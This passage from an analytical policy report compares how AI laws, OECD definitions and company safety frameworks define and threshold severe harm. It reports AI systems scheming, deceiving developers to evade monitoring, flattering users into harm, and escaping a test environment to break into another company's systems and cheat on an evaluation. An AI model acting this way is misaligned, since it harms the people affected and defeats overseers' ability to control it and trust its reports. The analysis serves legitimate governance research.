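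Separate scales also take much more work. In the Delphi study, an expert who knew about all 24 risks had to divide up 100 points 48 times, twice for each risk, with and without extra precautions. Repeating this for each of the ten columns would have taken 480 answers. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that reducing a whole system to one number loses critical information, so as a compromise they also sort the results under six headings, such as governance breakdown and public health. But by then assessors have already graded every harm on the same six levels, so any mistake in the equivalences between harms carries over into the sorted results.

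*AI Harmonics* instead ranks harms by severity without saying how far apart they are. It argues that numerical scores are often arbitrary. Curators of one public database of AI incidents, for example, have given different severity ratings to the same incident. People may find it easier to agree that a wrongful arrest is worse than an offensive advertisement than to agree on how much worse. The paper uses reports of real incidents to measure how unevenly each kind of harm is spread across the ranking, and finds the greatest concentration in political and physical harms. The order of the categories stayed the same when the researchers changed how many labelled incidents they used.

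A ranking of harms is enough to decide which to look at first. But a government can't use a ranking alone to decide whether to accept ten harms of one rank to prevent a single harm of the next, because that depends on how much worse the next rank is. Most hard decisions about AI involve trade-offs like this, since a precaution against one harm usually costs money or makes another harm more likely.

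### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law tests whether a particular precaution is worth taking, which is easier to judge than how bad a harm is. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway fell on him. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliament used the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and engineers usually speak of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

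The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, illustrates the rule with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be. People can see the difference without knowing how many bruised knees equal a death, and they can usually recognise a gross disproportion between two goods even if the goods have no exact exchange rate.

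The rule alone does not solve the problem of infinite severity, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive combines the rule with an upper limit. It suggests that a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP matters most for the risks in between.

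The rule's main weakness for AI is that people disagree about what is practicable. Factory inspectors can compare an employer's precautions with decades of good practice, but there is little settled practice for the most capable AI models. A developer may also say that a three-month delay is impracticable because a rival won't wait. If a regulator accepts this excuse from every company, none of them will wait, so she has to judge whether the delay would be practicable if it applied to all of them.

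Timing also matters, because precautions often become harder to take as a project goes on. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for focusing their safety arguments on the decision to release a finished model. By then, what the model learned in training is hard to change, and a precaution that was practicable a year earlier may no longer be.

Large decisions, such as whether to delay a technology that could cure diseases, still require weighing unlike harms against each other, but many smaller ones don't. A hospital worried about its doctors losing their skills could have them spend an hour a month examining recorded colonoscopies without AI. This would take little time and put no patient at risk, so the hospital should do it even if nobody can say how many deaths would be as bad as losing the skill.

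## What laws and company policies count

Legislators and AI companies have had to decide which harms to list and how bad each one must be to count. American states have mostly chosen deaths, injuries and property damage from sudden events. European rules cover many more kinds of harm but require developers to assess only a few of them in every case. Companies have set very high thresholds or left words such as "severe" undefined.

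### California's threshold

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

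- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing this risk, but it does not ban models that carry it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The definition therefore mainly determines what companies must cover in their plans.

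Dividing $1 billion by 50 implies a rate of $20 million per casualty. That is twice the rate Wisakanto and colleagues usually apply to a death, and 200 times the rate implied by the top level of the scale in Saeri and colleagues' survey. The comparison is rough, because California counts a serious injury the same as a death, and legislators may have chosen the thresholds only because they are round numbers. An assessor also cannot add the two kinds of loss together. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds, even though the total loss would be $1.8 billion at $20 million per casualty.

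The words "single incident" exclude much more. Suppose a model runs scams without supervision, and 200,000 people lose an average of $10,000 each, or $2 billion in all. A court would probably treat the thefts as one incident if a single automated campaign carried them out over a weekend. But if thousands of unconnected gangs used the model over a year, there would be thousands of incidents, each far below the threshold. The Act does not define "incident", so a court might have to decide how closely connected the thefts must be to count as one.

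Diffuse harm almost never meets the definition. If a model gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people and caused 1,000 extra deaths a year, the deaths would not count, because there would be no single incident and giving bad advice is not one of the three behaviours. A cyberattack can also fall outside the definition if a human hacker closely supervises the model throughout.

SB 53 covers intangible property as well as buildings and machines, but a fall in share prices does not count, according to the committee's analysis. Lost jobs presumably don't count either, since a job is not ordinarily the worker's property. The 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing from the American economy would therefore not count, even if someone proved that AI caused all of the losses.

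The Act also covers deception narrowly. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even when nobody is hurt, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But developers do not have to report a model that deceives millions of voters unless the deception leads to one of the kinds of disaster the Act lists.

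Under one exclusion, a developer is not responsible for information that people could already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). The developer can therefore cite a library book as an existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion is better designed than it first appears because it prevents developers from using the excuse that a rival would have released an equally dangerous model anyway. Allowing that excuse is the main danger of measuring only total harm.

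The Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A president who replaced soldiers with AI systems loyal to him might stay within that exclusion until he attempted a coup.

SB 53 does not grade human extinction separately from other incidents that kill more than 50 people. Permanent disempowerment counts only if it comes with deaths, injuries or property damage in a single incident. SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53, covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A court might have read that last phrase as covering some societal harms, but SB 53 has no similar phrase.

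### New York and Illinois

An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, available from the New York State Senate, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final text, also from the Senate, lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and adopts California's wording. California had also lowered its threshold from more than 100 deaths in an earlier version of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

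New York's amendments made the definition broader in one way and narrower in others. The final Act covers a case where terrorists use a model's help to kill 60 people in one chemical attack, which the early bill would not have covered. But the final Act adds a "single incident" condition, so it does not cover poisoners who use a model's help to kill 120 people in 120 separate chemical attacks, as the early bill apparently would have. The early bill also covered a model acting with limited human intervention if a person doing the same thing would be committing any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The final Act names only four crimes and cyberattacks.

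The early bill would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act relies instead on published plans, incident reports and fines, so a model that meets its definition of catastrophic risk creates documentation and reporting duties for the developer but is not barred from release.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. The states differ in how they might revise them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its task does not include the harm threshold. From 2028, New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its yearly report.

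New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers can already register, according to EconoTimes' November article *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law with a "virtually identical" definition takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

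Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. California and the other two states let developers meet some of their duties by following equivalent federal standards, if any appear. For now, a harm outside California's definition is generally outside the other two states' definitions too.

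### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains two definitions that matter here. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

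Suppose an AI-run cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity for three days, killing 12 hospital patients and causing $600 million in damage. This is too small to be a catastrophe under California's definition, but it is a serious incident in Europe, where one death is enough. The blackout alone might not qualify in Europe, because the disruption has to be irreversible and engineers restored the power.

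Under the item on fundamental rights, a system that unlawfully treats one ethnic group worse could cause a serious incident even if it harms nobody's health or finances. This covers part of what Smuha calls societal harm, but somebody still has to discover the unequal treatment. Other societal harms, such as a loss of public trust in a court, do not necessarily breach anyone's rights, so the item may not cover them.

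The AI Act also defines "systemic risk", a term it applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to their "high-impact capabilities", have a significant effect on the European market and be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". This definition is much broader than California's list but sets no numerical thresholds.

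The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that must manage these risks. According to CSET (2025), regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign. Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI expressed support.

The Code groups the harms in the Act into five types of risk, which can overlap: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, false content, threats to democratic processes, economic insecurity and concentration of power. They also include "non-human welfare", so a company has to consider animals. None of the examples mentions future generations.

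A company that signs must draw on these examples when it lists the risks its model might pose, and must then decide which of them are systemic. But there are four risks it has to assess every time, whatever it decides about the others:

- Weapons: the model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or cause accidents with such materials.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
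- Cyber offence: the model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could enable the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

A company could therefore consider concentration of power, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, and do nothing more about it, which it could not do with cyberattacks. CSET adds that companies choose how much risk to accept but must set measurable limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax a limit just before a release.

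Loss of control is the closest of the four to existential harm, and it counts even if nobody dies. But control of a model is different from control of the future. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people in general could lose their influence even while each company could still direct, modify and shut down every model it owned.

Harmful manipulation is an epistemic harm, but it covers only part of that category. The word "strategic" suggests that somebody, or perhaps the model, is trying to change people's minds. A chatbot that confirms one man's delusion because it agrees too readily does not obviously fit, since the harm doesn't target a large population or an important decision-maker. Doctors who lose a skill and pupils who all learn the same three facts don't fit either. A company might have to consider these harms as risks to public health or society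 as a whole, but the Code does not name them among the risks that companies must always assess.

The Code also lists features that can make a risk more likely to count as systemic, including speed, the ability to set off further risks, and being "difficult or impossible to reverse". None of these features is required, so a slow harm can still count. Irreversibility is the closest the Code comes to covering intergenerational harm, because later generations have to live with whatever people today cannot undo.

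The Code's broad list of harms applies to only a few companies, which its drafters assumed would number between 5 and 15. They warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might soon capture hundreds of models, and they wanted the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced. This focus makes sense for bioweapons, which require unusual capabilities, but less so for epistemic harm, since a cheap, ordinary model can reduce the range of ideas people meet if enough of them use it.

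### Incidents and disasters

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed definitions for governments to share. They are not legally binding. Unlike the American definitions, they allow an AI incident to be a "series of events" as well as a single event or circumstance, so 120 separate poisonings could count as one incident.

The OECD's list of harms resembles the AI Act's: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property or the environment. It also includes violations of labour and intellectual property rights and harm to "communities", which brings it closer to covering societal harm than injury and property damage alone would. A serious incident involves a death or a grave form of one of the other harms.

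An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. Under this definition, the blackout would be a disaster if the city needed outside help, and perhaps not if it had enough generators. This is a sensible way to grade societal harm because it measures an event's effect on society without converting everything into deaths.

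However, the OECD's definition is not a test of existential harm. A flood that leaves a town needing help has exceeded the town's ability to cope, but the town can recover within a year. The definition includes long-lasting effects but doesn't separate them from permanent ones. The OECD's definitions also don't list damage to knowledge, so an assessor would have to record a loss of trust in reliable news as harm to a community or a violation of rights.

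### What companies call severe

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best policy already published by any of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

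Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so outsiders can't hold the companies to a clear limit. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, and tended to concentrate on familiar dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

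The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that killed 500 people would fall short of that threshold but far exceed the one in California's SB 53. OpenAI must therefore still address such an accident in the plan it publishes under that law.

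Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures as examples of catastrophe: thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted only devastation that the model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. That last condition would let a company argue that a rival's equally dangerous model could have caused the same harm, so California's "materially contribute" is a better test for an industry with several competitors.

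Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do before, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI describes the last criterion as harm that people feel immediately, or that becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Because of the word "or", a slow harm can still qualify if nobody can undo it. Permanent lock-in would pass this test even if it took decades. The test is hard to apply early enough, though. Ten years before the last competent doctor retires, a country can still train replacements, so the loss of skill looks remediable. An assessor could reach the same conclusion every year until it was no longer true. Assessors would therefore need to ask whether people are likely to use a remedy in time, as well as whether one exists.

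Requiring that a risk be measurable can also leave out severe harms that nobody yet has a good way to measure. The tracked categories in OpenAI's framework in 2025 were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, none of which covers damage to institutions or knowledge as a harm of its own. Still, it is reasonable for a company to concentrate on what it can test, and a vague category might only produce vague reports.

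### Persuasion on and off the list

OpenAI used to track one epistemic risk, persuasion. It was one of four categories in the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it rated persuasion just inside the medium level and the other three categories low.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The GPT-4o version that moved British opinions by about 12 points was dated a month earlier. The company said it would instead handle the risk through measures including its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

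Persuasion fits some of the five criteria better than others. Researchers can measure it with an ordinary experiment, but it is much harder to show that persuasion alone would kill thousands of people. Whether the harm looks remediable may depend on whether OpenAI assesses single conversations or the effect of a large campaign on a government. Someone who changes their mind can usually change it back, but a nation can't easily rerun an election once the winner has taken office and replaced the judges.

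Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The first version, published in May 2024, did not include persuasion among the capabilities to watch, although the company's researchers had tested models for persuasion and deception earlier that year. The new category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

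That was two months after the European Commission published a Code which lists harmful manipulation as one of its four specified risks, though the timing alone doesn't show that the Code caused the change. Within one year, two leading companies made opposite decisions about the same risk. A company that signs the Code has to assess manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out.

### A safety case without a definition

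An external review of Google DeepMind's work shows the consequences of leaving a harm undefined. The company had published a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

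Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the safety case never defined "severe harm". They found a partial definition in another Google DeepMind paper, which describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". That paper puts existential risks at one end of the range, as clear examples, and harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, at the other. It leaves everything in between for society to decide.

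The company has a point about who should decide how many deaths are acceptable, since a private laboratory has no special authority to do so. But as Barrett and colleagues reply, society has not agreed on an answer, so the company should at least state what scale of harm its argument covers. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether a given disaster would prove the argument wrong.

The exclusion of regular harms is harder to defend. Road crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year, yet on this definition no single crash is severe because crashes are common. By the same reasoning, a new harm would stop being severe once people got used to it. AI-assisted fraud that ruined a few families every day would never qualify, however many families it ruined in total, so the definition excludes diffuse harm even more firmly than California's does.

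For their review, Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on the RAISE Act and a severity scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

The reviewers then looked for disasters that had needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. They treat both as clear evidence that severe harm doesn't require expert stealth.

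The CrowdStrike case supports them, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their own $1 billion threshold. If severe harm must "significantly harm humanity", perhaps neither case counts. The strength of the objection depends on what "severe harm" means, and Google DeepMind did not define it.

The thresholds with numbers also imply very different exchange rates between casualties and money.

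| Source of threshold | Casualties | Financial loss | Implied rate per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early New York bill | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| California, and New York's final Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million, taking 2,000 people and $200 billion |
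| Barrett and colleagues | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | About $10 million per death |

New York halved its casualty threshold but kept its financial threshold the same, doubling the number of dollars per casualty. This suggests that nobody was trying to set a consistent dollar value for a life. The financial thresholds also cover different losses. California and New York count damage to property, while OpenAI and the reviewers count wider economic losses. Much of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage was lost business, so if a model had caused it, the outage might have met the reviewers' threshold but not California's.

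### The texts side by side

The next table shows how far each law or policy covers the four kinds of harm. A law or policy may name a harm explicitly, or cover it only when that harm involves something else it lists, such as a death.

| Text | Existential | Epistemic | Societal | Intergenerational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only through deaths, injuries or property damage in one incident | No, unless it leads to a listed disaster | No, unless it leads to a listed disaster | Only delayed deaths, injuries or property damage from one incident |
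| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Through deaths, with no separate grade | Only if it breaches rights or causes another listed harm | Partly, through fundamental rights and infrastructure | Partly, through environmental damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, as loss of control over a model | Manipulation always assessed; false content an example | Democratic processes and concentration of power are examples | Not named, but irreversibility counts |
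| OECD definitions | Disasters included, with no test of permanence | Not named | Yes, through rights and harm to communities | Not named, but long-lasting effects count |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Through mass casualties or economic damage | Persuasion removed | No tracked category | Not named, but irremediable harm can qualify |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, as a clear case of severe harm | Manipulation added in September | No separate category | Not named |

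## Whether a framework should cover all four

Most of the laws and policies in the last table concentrate on sudden disasters and largely leave others to deal with slow damage to knowledge, institutions and later generations. There is a serious argument for this narrower focus.

### The argument for a narrow list

The argument has three premises:

1. A framework can bind a developer only if assessors can observe the harm, trace it to that developer, and expect the developer to be able to prevent it.
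2. Diffuse, epistemic and far-future harms often fail at least one of these tests.
3. Other laws and ordinary politics can deal with whatever the framework leaves out.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends similar limits, allowing rules that single out a technology only if general rules are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a practical reason to start with frontier models: few companies build them, so governments can keep track of them without a huge expansion.

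Taken literally, the requirement that assessors observe the harm would exclude the worst catastrophes, because nobody has seen one. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that the probability of such harms is unknown and unquantifiable, so it makes little sense to call them risks. Companies measure the hazard instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, such as whether a model can troubleshoot the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. This is reasonable, but assessors should treat epistemic harm the same way, because researchers can measure how often a chatbot confirms delusions long before anyone can show the resulting harm to society.

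Regulators also don't always need to trace harm to one developer. Pollution regulators, for example, limit how much smoke each factory may emit without proving which factory's smoke made a particular child ill.

The strongest part of the premise is the requirement that the developer be able to prevent the harm. OpenAI used it to defend dropping persuasion from its framework, saying that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that society may well need to respond too, but that this doesn't excuse the company. He is right, and OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons supports him. The company tracks that danger closely while also promising to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. If needing society's help were a reason to drop a risk, OpenAI would have to drop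 biological weapons from its framework too.

*ASTRA*, an Indian proposal by Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), counts something as an AI safety risk if releasing a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. It therefore excludes cognitive atrophy, labour market disruption and digital addiction, though it describes these as some of the most existential threats AI poses. The test is simple and useful, but some of the earlier examples show that it doesn't exclude every slow or diffuse harm.

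| Harm | Can an assessor observe it, or its source? | Can she trace it to one developer? | Could a new version of the AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design | The model's abilities, yes | Often | Largely |
| A chatbot confirming delusions | Yes, by sampling conversations | Yes | Largely |
| Doctors losing the skill to check AI | Yes, by testing doctors | Only in part | In part, if the AI made doctors look first |
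| Entry-level jobs that companies never create | Only against an assumed trend | No | Hardly |
| A regime that AI makes permanent | Some warning signs | Perhaps | In part, if the AI refused to help |

So the second premise is true of missing jobs, half true of lost skills, and false of chatbots that agree too readily.

Existing practice gives the third premise some support. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a layered approach, in which rules for frontier models sit on top of rules for areas such as housing and consumer protection, and each regulator concentrates on what it does best. A housing regulator already knows what a discriminatory letting decision looks like, whether a person or a model made it.

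But existing laws against a harm aren't enough reason to leave it off the list. Attacking people with germs and breaking into computers were crimes long before frontier AI, yet most frontier frameworks cover both. The usual justification is that AI makes old dangers faster and larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) reached that conclusion after an 18-month project on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The same reasoning could justify covering old ways of misleading voters.

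Politics is least able to deal with harms that damage politics itself. Voters who can't find out what is happening can't demand a law against it, and a ruler who no longer needs his subjects can ignore them. People who lose their jobs to AI can still organise and vote, so the premise holds reasonably well for them, as long as elections still work. The narrow argument is therefore a good reason to keep job losses out of a developer's binding duties, but a poor reason to leave out manipulation, flattery of delusions or help with a coup.

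### The argument for a wide list

Supporters of a wide list say that companies neither measure nor spend money on harms that nobody has listed. OpenAI provides a rough test of this claim. After dropping persuasion from its own framework, it wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe. This document includes harmful manipulation, as the European Code requires. It sets out three tiers of risk for each of the other categories (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

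Listing the harm brought it back into the company's safety documents but has not yet produced a threshold. It seems likely that a list is necessary but not enough, and that a regulator also has to ask for a measurement by some date, though a supporter of narrow lists could call the missing threshold proof that long lists create paperwork.

Another argument is that slow harms may be the irreversible ones. Everybody knows that power has to be restored after a blackout, but nobody works to restore a skill that disappears over twenty years. This is true of some slow harms, but speed is a poor guide to permanence, so an assessor should ask about permanence directly. Extinction could be quick, for example, and call centre employment could recover from a slow decline.

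People who care only about catastrophe also have a reason to want a framework that covers other harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI systems already in use could plausibly affect previously identified existential risks. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe reliable sources would cope worse with an engineered pandemic. The paper shows that present harm and existential risk overlap, but it says little about AI's benefits, so it doesn't show that present systems raise the risk overall.

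### When a wrong goal becomes a hazard

Another argument for a wide framework is that one that counts only thousands of deaths may ignore a danger until it is very large. The clearest case is goal misspecification, in which an AI system has a slightly wrong goal. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this might start to count when it causes actual damage, when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming.

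Suppose a company trains an assistant on users' ratings, and it learns to please people instead of informing them. In its first year it praises bad essays. By the third year hospitals use it to manage supplies, and because managers like good news, it tells them they have enough. In the fifth year it does this during an epidemic, and 3,000 people die for lack of drugs.

The assistant's wrong goal matters from the fifth year if only actual deaths count, and might matter from the third if foreseeable deaths count. By the safety engineers' definition, the goal was a hazard as soon as the assistant learned it, when changing the training would have been easiest.

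Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that companies don't wait for people to die before acting, since OpenAI's threshold applies to what a model could do. But to apply such a threshold, someone has to foresee how flattering essays could lead to empty pharmacies, and in the first year hardly anyone would.

A framework can require developers to record every hazard from the start and use a threshold to determine how much they must do about each one. One argument for a threshold is that every model has slightly wrong goals, so a regulator who demanded action on all of them would achieve nothing. Recording a hazard takes little effort, and safety engineers already do it. They log each hazard and what they have done about it, and they name someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

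A framework that covers all four kinds of harm also lets developers take credit for progress that a count of deaths would miss. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research on a training method that reduced the risk of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

Other critics object to putting existential harm first. In September 2026, leaders of the top AI companies published warnings about where the technology was heading, including one that raised the possibility of human extinction. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, complain that imagined catastrophes now dominate the discussion, at the expense of what AI is doing to people and their rights today. They add that treating risk as something inside a model leaves it to the companies and technical experts who test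 models.

Their best example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, although they described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in. This is a strong objection to how people investigate such incidents, but a weaker one to listing loss of control, since an investigator can list it and still ask who approved the test.

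Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) criticised the first draft of the European Code for listing remote dangers and nearly omitting careless commercial use of AI on an enormous scale, which it expected to be the main source of harm. Its examples were faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide outage and systems that decide who receives unemployment benefit. It also argued that the list suited large developers, who had already written policies on the same few dangers, and burdened small ones, who depend on shared research.

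Hugging Face has a commercial interest in lighter rules for small developers. It called loss of control "speculative", a claim that became harder to defend when someone else's AI broke into Hugging Face's systems less than two years later. Its complaint about omissions is still valid. The draft Code included discrimination at scale among its six risks, but the final Code leaves it out of the four that companies must always assess.

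In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about research. They used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that AI safety treats catastrophes that affect some people as catastrophes, but treats those that affect Black people as mere bias.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers in 2020 | 0.5% (34 papers) | 4.6% (318) |
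| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% (1,282) | 6.0% (1,213) |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Names Black or African-diaspora communities | None of 2,182 | 77 of 4,226 |

Only eight of the safety papers mention race, partly because the classification rules usually put social bias in language models under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and also checked the wording of abstracts separately from the labels. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some discussion of race.

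These figures are good evidence that safety researchers pay little attention to racial harm, but much weaker evidence that safety has displaced research on it. Ethics papers rose slightly as a share of all papers while safety grew, and papers on race rose from 17 to 69 a year. At the technical conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent.

Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so safety research is not mostly about catastrophe either. Far more papers were about how models work internally or how to attack and train them, though preventing catastrophe may be a distant motive for some of that work.

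In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument formally. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm by increasing investment in AI, helping technology executives dominate policy, and turning the attention of companies and politicians to the future. They find little support for any of these steps. For instance, they argue that ChatGPT better explains the investment, and that executives dominated policy in other industries without any talk of extinction. They also point out that California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic AI risk in 2024 while signing several about deepfakes, though that example is weaker now because California enacted a law about catastrophic risk in 2025. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction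 risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

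The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second survey, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest survey found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

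The experiment used only five headlines and measured only opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it leaves open whether existential warnings affect funding, expertise or what regulators attend to. Individual readers can evidently worry about two kinds of harm at once, but a safety team with ten staff may find it harder to attend to both.

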